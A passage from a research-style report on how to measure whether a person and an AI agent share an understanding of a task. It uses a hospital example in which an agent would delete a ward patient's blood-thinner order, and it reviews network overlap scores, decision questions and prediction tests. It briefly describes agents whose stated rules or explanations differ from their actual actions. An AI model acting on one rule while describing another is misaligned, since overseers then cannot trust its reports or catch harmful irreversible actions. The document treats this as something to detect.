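Suppose the pharmacist's ratings put "stale" at a distance of 1 from "inactivity", "inactivity" at 3 from "order history", and "stale" at 5 from "order history". The route from "stale" to "order history" through "inactivity" is 1 + 3 = 4, shorter than the direct distance of 5, so Pathfinder omits the direct link. The distances come from an example by Lim and Klein, who explain that omitting such links reduces noise in the ratings. It also discards information. If the agent had rated "stale" and "order history" as completely unrelated, at a distance of 7, but rated the other two pairs as she did, the two networks would look identical.

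The software can also check whether somebody rated the pairs carefully. Two concepts with similar relations to all the others should usually be close to each other, and a coherence score measures how well the ratings fit this pattern. Pathfinder Networks' *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that a coherence below 0.15 may mean that the rater did not take the task seriously or did not understand the concepts.

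### How C can hide the difference that matters

The best-known measure of overlap between two networks is Pathfinder's C, which stands for closeness. A concept's neighbours are the concepts linked directly to it. For each concept, the researcher counts the neighbours that appear in both networks and divides by the number that appear in at least one. C is the average of these fractions across all concepts. It is 1 if the networks are identical and 0 if they have no links in common.

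Suppose the hospital chooses ten concepts and the two networks differ in only one link. The pharmacist connects "stale" with "patient status" and the agent does not. Each of these two concepts has two other neighbours in both networks.

| Concept | Pharmacist's neighbours | Agent's neighbours | Shared ÷ all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Patient status, inactivity, clear | Inactivity, clear | 2/3 |
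| Patient status | Stale, ward, discharge date | Ward, discharge date | 2/3 |
| Each of the other eight | The same as the agent's | The same as the pharmacist's | 1 |

C = (2/3 + 2/3 + 8) ÷ 10 = 0.93

The missing link would have protected the man on the blood thinner. C would be just as high if the partners instead disagreed about a harmless link, such as the one between "migration" and "file format", provided that those concepts also had two shared neighbours each. With 20 concepts and the same single difference, C would rise to 0.97.

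Current Pathfinder software uses a simpler measure, the number of links that both networks contain divided by the number that either contains. If the pharmacist's network has 11 links and the agent's has only 10 of those, the overlap is 10/11, or 0.91. Pathfinder Networks made the change because nobody had worked out what values of C to expect by chance. The overlap expected by chance is easy to calculate for the newer measure. Two random networks with 11 and 10 links, out of 45 possible ones, would share about 2.4 links on average, an overlap of about 0.13.

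Scores above 0.9 would be extraordinary for two people. Lim and Klein, using the newer measure, found that the soldiers' task networks overlapped by an average of 0.20 ten weeks after the teams had formed. The three army captains who served as experts averaged 0.71 with one another. In the simulated city, Resick and colleagues' teams averaged 0.27 on C. If the hospital had based its pass mark on human teams' scores, it would have let the agent start work.

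The network also shows only one of the three differences between the pharmacist and the agent, because a relatedness rating records that two concepts are connected but not how. Both partners connect "stale" with "inactivity", but the pharmacist's cutoff is 90 days and the agent's is 30. Both also connect "clear" with "active list", but she wants to archive the orders and the agent is going to delete them.

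### Does overlap predict how well a team works?

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, studied 56 pairs of students who flew missions in a flight-combat simulation. Each student separately rated pairs of concepts about the task and about the team, and the researchers calculated how closely the partners' ratings matched. Students with more similar mental models worked together better, and those who worked together better got better results. The researchers found no significant direct link between similarity and performance, so similar models seem to have helped by making it easier to coordinate, cooperate and communicate. The pharmacist and the agent had little contact after Friday evening, so this benefit might not apply to their kind of work.

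Lim and Klein did find a direct link between similar models and performance, in a study of 71 army teams. Three weeks after the soldiers filled in their ratings, assessors scored each team on six exercises, such as laying an ambush and evacuating injured comrades. The similarity of the soldiers' task models correlated with performance at 0.29, and the similarity of their team models at 0.21. Lim and Klein suggest that similar models may matter more when a team has no time to talk.

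*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies of human teams, including both of these. It looked separately at performance and at team process, which means what members do together, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error.

| Method | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
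|---|---|---|
| All methods | 0.22 (1,238 teams) | 0.33 (1,363 teams) |
| Pathfinder networks | 0.31 (116 teams) | 0.31 (287 teams) |
| Card sorts and concept maps | 0.17 (208 teams) | 0.31 (411 teams) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (302 teams) | 0.39 (566 teams) |

For the questionnaires in the last row, team members answered questions about the task or the team on fixed scales. Researchers then calculated how similar the answers were, rather than asking members to rate how well their team agreed. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that a measure has to capture the structure of people's knowledge to predict how they work together, while almost any measure predicts how well they perform.

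The evidence for the conclusion about teamwork is thin. The Pathfinder figure comes from three studies and the questionnaire figure from five, and the studies used different teams and tasks. The questionnaire results varied so much that the plausible range for the true correlation runs from −0.52 to 0.43. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against detailed comparisons between methods until more studies are available. If the hospital cared only about performance, the table would give it no reason to prefer networks to a questionnaire.

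### What a correlation of 0.33 means for one team

A correlation of 0.33 means differences in overlap account for about 11% of the variation in performance (0.33² = 0.11). If both scores follow a bell curve, a team with above-average overlap has about a 61% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% for a team chosen at random. A team two standard deviations above average in overlap, higher than almost 98% of teams, still has about a 24% chance of below-average performance.

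A correlation of this size is useful to an organisation that trains hundreds of teams. If overlap causes good performance, a course that raised overlap by one standard deviation should raise average performance by a third of a standard deviation. But overlap may not be the cause, because a good sergeant might both give soldiers similar ideas and make them better at ambushes. For one pharmacist working with one agent on one Friday, the correlation gives almost no basis for deciding whether to go ahead.

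Average performance is also a poor guide to rare, serious errors. The agent could handle 3,000 orders correctly, delete one that a patient needs, and still get an excellent score on most performance measures. Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, studied a problem closer to the hospital's. They compared the shared mental models of 306 air traffic controllers with safety and efficiency records from 47 airports. Neither of the two types of shared model they measured had a significant linear relationship with safety or efficiency, but the combination of the two predicted both.

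A study with one result per airport would miss a true correlation of 0.33 almost four times in ten, so finding no relationship is weak evidence that overlap doesn't matter for safety. But the result is a reason not to assume that what improves a team's average score also prevents accidents.

### When one partner is an AI

A language model can rate the same pairs as a person. The pharmacist might need ten minutes for 45 pairs, while the agent could rate them in seconds and repeat the ratings many times as a check. If ten copies of the agent's session, each given the pairs in a different order, produce networks that differ from one another as much as they differ from the pharmacist's, the comparison is meaningless.

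The wording of the question also matters. If someone asks a language model how closely "stale" and "patient status" are related, it may give the pair a 6 based on general knowledge about hospitals from its training data. The hospital should instead ask how far patient status affects which orders the agent will treat as stale in this job. A high coherence score would not reveal that the answers came from general knowledge, because such answers are likely to be coherent.

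Designers can also write the agent's model explicitly, as a list of goals, roles, procedures and definitions that the software uses to decide what to do. Scheutz proposed in 2017 that human-AI teams would become more effective if they used shared mental models, according to Walsh and Feigh's *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (2023). An explicit model makes the agent's ratings unnecessary, and the pharmacist could read that "stale" means "not edited for 30 days" and correct the definition. But somebody has to write the model, and it may reflect the designer's idea of the task rather than the pharmacist's. A language model that only receives the list as text may not follow it.

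A robot often has a policy, which specifies what it will do in each situation. Researchers can ask a person what she expects the robot to do in the same situations and compare her answers with the policy. Nikolaidis and Shah took a similar approach in their work on cross-training, in which a person and a robot switch roles to learn a shared plan. This method compares actions directly and needs no ratings from the robot. It is harder to use with a language model, which has no finite list of situations to go through.

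There is some experimental evidence that people and AI systems work better together when they have models of each other. In the last of a series of experiments on decisions, Walsh and Feigh varied what the person knew about the task and the AI, and whether the AI took the person into account. This produced five kinds of team:

- In one, the person knew both the task and the AI well, and the AI took the person into account.
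- In another, each had a good model of the other, but the person's knowledge of the task was incomplete.
- Two groups had a one-way model, so that either only the person or only the AI had a good model of the other.
- In the last, neither did.

People with incomplete knowledge of the task scored about 13% lower than those with complete knowledge, and people who also lacked a good model of the AI scored about 22% lower. Whether the AI took the person into account made no significant difference to the score, but when it did not, people took about eight seconds longer and made about five more mouse clicks to look up information.

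The effects of the one-way models depended on who held them. People who understood the AI could compensate when it ignored their goals, but they needed more time and effort. When only the AI had a good model of its partner, people put in little effort, scored significantly worse than those in two-way teams and had much more varied results. The abstract of Walsh's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, likewise reports that two-way models improved team performance and that one-way models had both good and bad effects.

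These results suggest that the pharmacist needs to understand the agent even if the agent understands her very well. However, the AI that took people into account tried to maximise the team's score, while the other version tried to maximise its own, so some of the benefit may have come from better advice rather than shared understanding.

Walsh and Feigh also did not test a way to detect misunderstandings. They created the differences themselves, through the instructions and the AI's objective, and used a quiz to check that people had learned what they were supposed to know. In 2022, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* concluded that the field still lacked effective ways to measure shared mental models between people and AI.

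### Making the comparison more useful

The hospital could give more weight to concepts where a mistake would do more harm. If "stale" and "patient status" each counted ten times as much as the other concepts, C in the example would fall from 0.93 to 0.76:

Weighted C = (10 × 2/3 + 10 × 2/3 + 8) ÷ 28 = 0.76

That is still far above the scores of most human teams. And anyone who knew enough to choose these weights could have asked the agent whether patient status affects which orders are stale. Listing the links that appear in only one network would be better than averaging. Here there is only one such link, and the pharmacist would see at once why it matters. Unlike one good question, though, the 45 ratings cover every pair of the chosen concepts, including pairs that nobody suspected.

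They do not cover concepts that are missing from the list. If the hospital had left out "patient status", the two networks would have been identical and C would have been 1. One remedy is to have each partner write its own list first. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* points out that this makes the structures harder to compare, but a difference between the lists can itself be a warning, for example if the pharmacist writes down "discharged patients" and the agent doesn't. Both lists should also include the possible actions as separate concepts, such as "archive" and "delete". The pharmacist's network might then link "clear" to "archive", while the agent's might link it to "delete".

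Partners with identical networks can both be wrong, so researchers also compare each partner's network with those of experts. In the army teams, accuracy was measured as the overlap between a task model and the captains' average model. It correlated with performance at 0.42, compared with 0.29 for similarity. Resick and colleagues found that teams whose networks were closer to the experts' made more effective decisions after a simulated earthquake, while similarity between members made no significant difference. But Lim and Klein cite two studies, from 2000 and 2005, that found no significant link between performance and the accuracy or quality of the models. In the 2005 study, however, teams did best when they shared high-quality models of teamwork.

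Scoring against experts works only if there is a right answer. Even the captains, who each had at least five years of service, had an overlap of only 0.71 on the task and 0.59 on teamwork. The hospital's written records policy would be a safer standard than an average of three pharmacists' opinions, because averaging can hide a crucial disagreement between experts, just as it does between partners.

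A language model's ratings, like its other answers, may not match its actions. The hospital could instead build the agent's network from the agent's database command, linking "stale" to whatever fields the command uses to select orders. Pathfinder allows this because, according to its manual, *Pathfinder APP*, it accepts any measure of how things are related, not only ratings. The resulting network would not link "stale" to patient status. However, this method works only after the agent has written the command, and a pharmacist who can read the command doesn't need the network.

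The main practical obstacle is the effort these methods take. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus note that card sorts and pairwise ratings are least feasible in the medical, military and disaster-response settings where shared mental models probably matter most. A pharmacist who delegates a job in one sentence will not rate 45 pairs of concepts first. She might do it once for a job that the agent repeats every month, because a mental model changes slowly, but the hospital would need to redo the agent's half of the comparison whenever it changed the agent's model or instructions.

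## Giving both partners the same decision questions

A decision question describes a situation that the plan did not foresee and asks what should happen next. For example, the hospital can describe the blood thinner order to the agent and ask what it would do. Both partners answer separately, and somebody compares their choices and, ideally, their reasons. Researchers call it a divergent answer when the two choose differently.

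This takes much less effort than rating 45 pairs of concepts. On Friday afternoon, a colleague could put three questions to the pharmacist and to a copy of the agent's session:

1. The database goes offline on Sunday when half the orders are done. Should the agent carry on once it is back, or leave the rest until after the migration?
2. A woman went home five months ago, and nobody has touched her orders since. Should they stay on the active list or come off it?
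3. A man is still on a ward, and nobody has edited his blood thinner order for 40 days. Should the agent leave the order alone, archive it or delete it?

| Question | Pharmacist | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Database offline | Carry on, because the deadline is Monday | Carry on, because the deadline is Monday | Same choice, same reason |
| 2. Woman at home | Off the list, because she has left and her orders have been inactive for over 90 days | Off the list, because nobody has edited them for 30 days | Same choice, different reasons |
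| 3. Man on a ward | Leave it alone, because he is still a patient | Delete it, because nobody has edited it for 30 days | Divergent answer |

Only the third question shows the difference through the choices alone. The pharmacist would see "delete" next to "leave it alone" and could correct the agent before going home. The second question could also have shown a difference if it had offered "archive" and "delete" instead of the vague "come off it".

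### Four battalions and 32 surprises

Armies have a practical reason to care about such questions. Officers often have to act without reaching their superiors, in situations that their orders did not cover. US Army orders therefore include a statement of the commander's intent, which explains what the operation is for. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well these statements worked in four active-duty battalions. The study involved only people:

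1. Each battalion commander received an order from the level above and, with his staff, turned it into a battalion order with a statement of intent.
2. Four company commanders in each battalion wrote their own orders and briefed them back to him, which is itself a check on understanding.
3. An investigator read the orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, something stopped a company from completing its mission, though it could still serve the battalion commander's wider purpose. In the other, a company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next.
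4. The battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond.
5. Each company commander thought aloud on video about what he would do.
6. The battalion commander watched the videos and judged whether each response matched his intent.

This produced 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the responses, or 53%, as matching their intent, but Shattuck and Woods found that six of these were not real matches. In three, the company commander made the right choice by coincidence, staying where he was because he had misread the information. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the battalion commander's own answer, but he accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That leaves 11 real matches out of 32, or 34%.

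With so few episodes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 52%. Even 52% is low for officers who had just briefed their plans back to the person who gave the orders. The company commanders had worked for their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not match them noticeably more often.

A fixed set of options would have caught three of the six false matches, the lenient judgements, because a program that compares choices can't give credit for roughly correct reasoning. The program would still have counted the three coincidences as matches, for a total of 14. Somebody has to examine the reasons behind the choices to catch those.

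Reasons also help explain why answers differ. Some company commanders understood too little about tactics. One ordered a manoeuvre that his unit had no time to complete. Others refused to act without more information, or stuck to their assigned mission after an event elsewhere had made it less important. Only some of these commanders had misunderstood what their superior wanted, so explaining the intent again would not have fixed every failure. Company commanders who matched their superiors' intent had usually referred to the written statement, while the others generally had not.

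### Why the same choice can hide different reasons

Two partners can make the same choice by following different rules, as in the second hospital question, but their choices will differ when a case comes up in which the rules conflict. More questions about patients who left long ago would not reveal that the man on the ward will lose his drug, because the partners would agree on all of them.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated choices from reasons in a study of 121 people and AI advisors. In one example, a parent has to choose between a promotion and time with the children. One advisor might recommend family time because being there for the children matters, and another because turning down this offer leaves the parent free to accept a better one later. A parent who cares most about the children would agree with both recommendations, but the second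 advisor would presumably recommend taking the better offer when it came.

When participants chose which advisor to ask about a dilemma, their most common choice, at 40%, was the one that reasoned from their values but recommended the opposite decision to theirs. When they considered giving the advisors new tasks, their preferences moved towards the one that matched both their values and their decision. However, the researchers wrote the advisors' replies in advance and assigned them according to each person's answers to a questionnaire about values. The study therefore shows that people can tell shared choices from shared reasons, but not how often a person and an AI share either.

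The hospital can ask both partners to explain their choices and see whether their reasons differ. But the agent's explanation may not describe what determines its choice, so the hospital can also change one detail of the case and ask again. Suppose the colleague repeats the second question, but now the woman has spent those five months on a ward. The pharmacist would keep her orders on the list, and the agent would still remove them. This would show that the pharmacist's choice depends on patient status and the agent's does not, whatever reasons they give.

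Discussing the reasons for their answers may also bring partners' understanding closer together. In interviews, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014, *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*) noticed that commanders tended to ask one "what if" after another without exploring why an answer did or didn't fit their intent. They therefore gave army leaders a pocket card for discussing "what if" scenarios with their subordinates, with instructions to ask for the thinking behind each response.

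The researchers tried it with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. After 45 to 75 minutes of discussion, subordinates' answers to a questionnaire matched their leaders' answers significantly better than before. But the study had no control group, and the researchers had formed some of the teams at random for the study. Almost any conversation of that length might have improved the match between people who hardly knew each other.

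### Writing questions from a conversation

In the Army study, a person had to read all the orders and invent the surprises. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this work. The model reads a conversation that seems to have ended in agreement and writes multiple-choice questions that the participants might answer differently.

In Liu and colleagues' opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch, a programming tool, before debugging it. The engineer agrees and spends a week on the modern version, PyTorch, but the lead meant an old version written in a different language. Liu and colleagues point out that asking the two whether they disagree would not help, because people can't report a disagreement they haven't noticed.

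They define a hidden disagreement formally. After a conversation between partners A and B, let c_A(i) be what A would commit to on issue i, and c_B(i) what B would commit to. The set of hidden disagreements is then:

M = {i : c_A(i) ≠ c_B(i)}

M contains every issue on which the two partners would make different commitments, even though their conversation ended in apparent agreement. Each commitment depends on what was said, on the partner's publicly known role and expertise, and on private aims and unstated assumptions that the other partner can't see. For the pharmacist and the agent, M contains their three differences over the stale orders.

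The method for finding these issues has four steps:

1. The model reads the transcript and, where available, a short description of each participant's role and expertise. It writes a handful of questions, each with two to four plausible options.
2. Each participant answers every question without seeing the other's answers.
3. A program picks out the questions with divergent answers.
4. A validity filter removes those that don't reveal a real hidden disagreement. The difference must be meaningful and not a result of confusing wording. The participants must not have debated it openly already, and it must not repeat an earlier question.

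The model only proposes the questions, and the participants' own answers determine whether they disagree. In real meetings, the participants also do the filtering.

### How the questions performed on invented meetings

To test the method, Liu and colleagues needed conversations whose hidden disagreements were already known. They built IoA-Suite, a collection of invented meetings in fields such as medicine, law and software engineering ("IoA" stands for "illusion of alignment"). For each meeting, GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, invented two participants, planted several disagreements between them and wrote a conversation in which neither noticed the disagreements. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then played each participant and answered the questions, with access to that person's private aims and assumptions. GPT-5.4 also acted as the validity filter.

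The score combines precision (P) and recall (R). If A questions expose a planted disagreement and C questions fail, because the answers match or the filter rejects them, then:

P = A ÷ (A + C)

R = planted disagreements found ÷ all planted disagreements

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so a model can't get a good score by asking about everything. Questions that expose a real disagreement nobody planted don't affect the score.

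In one invented meeting, a product manager and a data scientist discuss software for detecting insider trading. They agree to "refresh the graph", the software's map of connections between people and companies. She means running the existing process again on recent data, while he means changing how the software builds the map. The meeting contains three other planted disagreements. IoA-Prober-8B, a small model that Liu and colleagues trained for this task, wrote five questions. Four each exposed a different planted disagreement, and the fifth repeated one of those four. Its precision was 4/5 and its recall 4/4, so its F1 was 2 × 0.8 × 1 ÷ 1.8 = 0.89.

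GPT-5.4 generated twelve questions about the same meeting and scored zero. One asked what "refresh the graph" meant, but its options included doing both things, and both simulated participants chose that option. IoA-Prober-8B's version of the question didn't include that option, and the participants chose different answers. The zero slightly understates GPT-5.4's performance, because three of its questions exposed real disagreements that nobody had planted.

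The figures below are averages over 300 test meetings. Each F1 figure is the average of the meetings' F1 scores, so it differs slightly from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall.

| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked to list hidden disagreements | 29.6% | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4, writing questions | 44.7% | 57.7% | 49.5% |
| IoA-Prober-8B, writing questions | 50.5% | 53.9% | 51.8% |
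| GPT-5.4, writing questions with access to private aims and assumptions | 80.3% | 84.3% | 82.0% |

All nine general models that Liu and colleagues tested did better when they wrote questions than when they listed disagreements, and GPT-5.4 did best. IoA-Prober-8B started from a model that scored 28.0%. It was trained first to imitate good questions by GPT-5.4, then on 1,200 invented meetings with F1 as the reward. Its lead over GPT-5.4 in the table is not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but catching up is notable for such a small model. IoA-Prober-8B still missed almost half of the planted disagreements.

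The last row suggests that the models mainly lacked information, not reasoning ability. When given a list of the participants' private aims and assumptions, even the untrained small model reached 75.8%. A real questioner would not have such a list, and the large gain is unsurprising because GPT-5.4 had invented the assumptions together with the disagreements they were supposed to cause.

Choosing the questions may be easier for a person and an AI agent than for two people, because the hospital can read the agent's instructions, plan and default settings but not the pharmacist's unstated assumptions. Seeing a 30-day default in the agent's settings, for example, would give the questioner an obvious reason to ask about an order that nobody has edited for 40 days.

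The simulation is also tidier than real life because its participants had definite views. When the researchers repeated a question, the participants gave the same answer about 97% of the time. A real person may never have thought about the issue and may pick an option on the spot. If that answer differs from the partner's, the difference would reveal a gap in the plan rather than conflicting beliefs. Finding that gap before work begins is still useful.

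### Eighteen real meetings

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on 18 real meetings, in which 43 people discussed research and software projects they were already working on together. Three models each wrote a set of questions from the transcript. The participants answered separately, without knowing which model had written which set. They then saw where their answers differed and marked whether each difference was a genuine hidden disagreement.

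IoA-Prober-8B found an average of 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, significantly more than GPT-5.4's 1.89. A disagreement counted as confirmed if at least one participant called it genuine. IoA-Prober-8B's average falls to 1.89 if a majority must agree, and to 1.22 if everyone must. Liu and colleagues defend the lenient rule by arguing that sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognise the disagreement. That is reasonable, but one person can also mistake a badly worded question for a real difference. Even under the strictest rule, an average meeting of about 35 minutes left at least one disagreement that everyone involved accepted as genuine and unresolved.

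Of the divergent answers to IoA-Prober-8B's questions, 94.5% were confirmed by at least one participant. This figure excludes the questions that everyone answered alike, so it isn't the precision of the whole set.

Nobody knows how many disagreements the meetings contained. The three models together found 87 different disagreements, and IoA-Prober-8B found 52.9% of them. Its true recall is lower if all three models missed any, which seems likely. The researchers also did not follow the projects to find out which disagreements would have caused trouble.

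They sorted both the planted and the confirmed disagreements into six types. The hospital examples here are invented. The first, third and fourth are the differences between the pharmacist and the agent.

| Type | What differs | Hospital example | Invented meetings | Real meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | The meaning of a word | "Clear" means archive or delete | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Referential | Which particular thing they have in mind | "The active list" is the pharmacy's or the ward's | 15.8% | 2.6% |
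| Criterial | The standard for judging something | Stale after 90 days without activity, or 30 without an edit | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Scopal | What the task includes | Discharged patients or all patients | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| Presuppositional | What one partner takes for granted | Somebody has already made a backup | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Procedural | How to do the work | Check each order or process them all at once | 13.3% | 20.7% |

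A few disagreements fitted none of these types. The figures for real meetings cover 116 confirmed findings, including some that more than one model found. They describe what the questions revealed, which may differ from what people misunderstand. Fewer than one in five findings were about the meaning of a word. A glossary would have settled what "clear" means in the hospital, but not whether the agent should check each order before acting.

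### When AI agents answer the questions

The questions also helped teams of AI agents. Liu and colleagues had two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, discuss difficult programming tasks before one of them wrote the code. In a second test, each agent in a group of three or four held part of the information needed to solve a problem. When the agents finished talking, they separately answered questions written by IoA-Prober-8B. If their answers differed, the agents had to explain their assumptions and discuss the difference.

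With the shared questions, success rose from 21.6% to 25.0% on the programming tasks and from 24.6% to 35.4% on the information-sharing problems. When the agents were only asked to look for hidden disagreements, the results were 21.0% and 26.2%. The questions also helped teams of stronger agents, using GPT-5.4, whose success rose from 28.4% to 31.1% on the programming tasks and from 66.2% to 73.8% on the information-sharing problems.

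For the small model, these gains amount to five more programming tasks out of 148 and seven more information-sharing problems out of 65, so chance may account for part of them. There is better evidence that the content of the questions mattered, and not only the amount of discussion they prompted. On the information-sharing problems, questions written by untrained Qwen3-8B prompted extra discussion as often as IoA-Prober-8B's did, and for a similar number of rounds. But they raised success by only 3.1 percentage points, compared with 10.8 for IoA-Prober-8B's.

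*CollabSim* (2026), which also studies only AI agents, repeats its questions at every turn. The agents describe the state of the task, what they think their partner is trying to do, and their own plan, and the researchers score how closely the answers match. Repeating the questions could catch a difference that develops after the work has begun, such as one caused by Saturday's readmission. However, comparing free descriptions requires some judgement of how similar they are, which comparing multiple-choice answers does not.

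### A person and an AI as the two respondents

Liu and colleagues tested people with other people and AI agents with other AI agents, but never a person with an AI. In the closest research, *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models asked questions to uncover a person's hidden goals, but another model that knew those goals answered in the person's place. This shows what a model can learn from a respondent that knows the goals, but not how a real person, such as a busy pharmacist, would answer.

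*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), a study of programmers, is a closer example. It describes an assistant that shows the user test cases, which are examples of what a program should do with a particular input. The user either says whether the example is right or supplies the correct output, and the assistant then drops the AI-written programs that behave differently. In effect, each test case gives the user and the AI the same decision question, with the programs' outputs serving as the AI's answers.

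People who judged the examples as right or wrong were significantly more likely to evaluate the AI's code correctly, and they reported less mental effort and took no longer. The hospital could do something similar once the agent has written its database command. A colleague could run the command on a test copy of the database containing an invented ward patient whose blood thinner order is 40 days old. The pharmacist says the order should stay, but the command would delete it. The result of running the command is stronger evidence than the agent's answer to a multiple-choice question, because an agent can describe one rule and carry out another.

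### Choosing what to ask

The third hospital question was easy to write because the story had already revealed the misunderstanding. On Friday, nobody at the hospital would have known to ask about a ward patient with an old order.

Looking for ambiguous words often fails. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to pick the four most ambiguous expressions in each conversation and ask about those, its F1 fell from 49.5% to 9.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 43.0% to 39.9%. The two models picked out the relevant expressions about equally often and differed mainly in the answer options they wrote. GPT-5.4 often listed general meanings of a word, so both participants' interpretations fitted the same option, while Gemini more often put them in separate options. The options for a question about "stale" therefore need to be based on what this pharmacist and this agent might each mean by it, rather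 than on the word's dictionary definitions.

Experts can write such options if they know which differences matter. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), cognitive scientists wrote medical emergency scenarios in which different kinds of decision-makers, such as a cautious person and a risk-taker, would choose different options. The researchers gave these scenarios to AI models. The hospital could write similar scenarios about how cautious the agent should be with old orders, but somebody would first have to list the important differences.

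An AI can also look for unusual cases and ask the user about them. In experiments reported in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), models asked people what they wanted in three areas, including content recommendation and moral reasoning. The answers were often more informative than instructions the people wrote themselves. Asking the pharmacist "Does this include patients who are still in the hospital?" would likewise have drawn out what she wanted. But if only she answers, nobody can check whether the agent's interpretation has changed, so both partners should then answer a question about a new case.

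Disagreement between AI models can also point to problems in their instructions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against their published specification, the document that says how they should behave. Frequent violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where models responded very differently. Some of these scenarios revealed conflicting principles, and others revealed wording that models interpreted differently.

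The hospital could give the pharmacist's instruction and some sample orders to several models and see where their decisions differ. If some delete the blood thinner order and others leave it, the hospital would know to ask her about that order. This could find the right question even if nobody had suspected a problem. But it would miss any misunderstanding that all the models shared, so the sample should include cases from the wards as well as cases the models invent.

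A short test that guaranteed agreement would be better still. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare such a test to a driving test. An AI agent would have to answer a small set of questions correctly to show that it shares a person's values. They proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify this even across infinitely many situations. Some of their results assume that the person's values form an explicit formula that scores each outcome, and that the agent chooses rationally. The pharmacist has no such formula for medication orders, and the agent may not follow one consistently. Her three questions can show that she and the agent disagree, but matching answers to all three would not prove that they agree about the next patient.

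## Testing whether each partner can predict the other

A colleague could ask the pharmacist what she thinks the agent will do with the blood thinner order, rather than what should happen to it. She would say that the agent will leave the order alone. If the colleague then ran the agent on a copy of the database and it deleted the order, the pharmacist would know on Friday that she had predicted the agent's behavior incorrectly.

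In a prediction test, one partner predicts what the other will do, and the score is the share of predictions that come true. Researchers who study explanations of AI call this a simulation test, because the person has to simulate the AI in her head. A prediction is correct if it matches what the AI does, so nobody has to decide which action is right. The test also works in the other direction, with the AI predicting what the person will do.

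### Predicting the AI's next action

In the simplest version, the person sees a new situation and predicts what the AI will do. The researcher then runs the AI and compares its action with the prediction. The share of correct predictions means little without a baseline. If the AI leaves 95 of every 100 orders alone, someone who always predicts that it will leave the order alone scores 95% without knowing anything about how it decides.

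*Model Cards for AI Teammates* includes a small test of this kind. Before playing the reconnaissance game, a third of the 60 participants read a six-page description of the agent, a third practised with it, and a third did neither. After four rounds with the agent, everyone answered three questions about what it would do. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Question | Read the description | Practised | Neither |
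|---|---|---|---|
| Will the agent go for a distant cluster of targets or a single one nearby? | 60% | 47% | 45% |
| Will it make a detour to identify targets on its way to an area? | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| Will it give priority to a quarter of the map with six more targets than the others? | 45% | 47% | 30% |

The answer to the last question is no, because the agent's rule requires a lead of at least seven. Most people in every group got this wrong, even though they had just worked with the agent for 16 minutes and it followed fixed rules. Similarly, the pharmacist might know that the agent goes by how long an order has been inactive and still have the wrong number of days.

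The groups' total scores did not differ to a statistically significant degree, and three questions are too few to show much about anyone's mental model. Still, among people who had read the description or practised, those with experience of AI averaged 1.45 correct answers out of 3, against 2.11 for the rest. This is relevant to a hospital that would ask its IT staff to check the agent. The researchers suspect that the experts relied on preconceptions that didn't fit this agent.

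### Predicting after an explanation

A language model has no short list of rules that people could read, but it can explain its answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict what the model will do in related cases. They call this property counterfactual simulatability, and they measured it as follows:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
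2. A language model writes related questions, called counterfactuals.
3. People read the explanation and infer how the model would answer each new question, or say that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The researchers put the new questions to the model and compare.

Precision = correct predictions ÷ questions that the explanation settles

For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly wasn't.

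On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% and GPT-3.5's about 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was, and the correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.01. Finding an explanation convincing is therefore almost no evidence that it will help a reader predict the model. Precision does seem to separate good explanations from bad ones, since it fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made models justify an answer they had rejected.

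Precision excludes the questions that an explanation doesn't settle, which were about 41% of those written for the general-knowledge test. Suppose the agent explains, "I remove stale orders so that the new system starts clean." That doesn't settle what will happen to the blood thinner order, so the order wouldn't be counted and precision could still be 100%. The hospital should keep a list of the unsettled cases and ask about them next.

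Chen and colleagues measured generality separately, as one minus the average similarity between the questions that an explanation settles. An explanation that covers very different cases therefore scores high. Generality had no correlation with precision either, so an explanation that seems to cover a wide range of cases can still mislead people about all of them.

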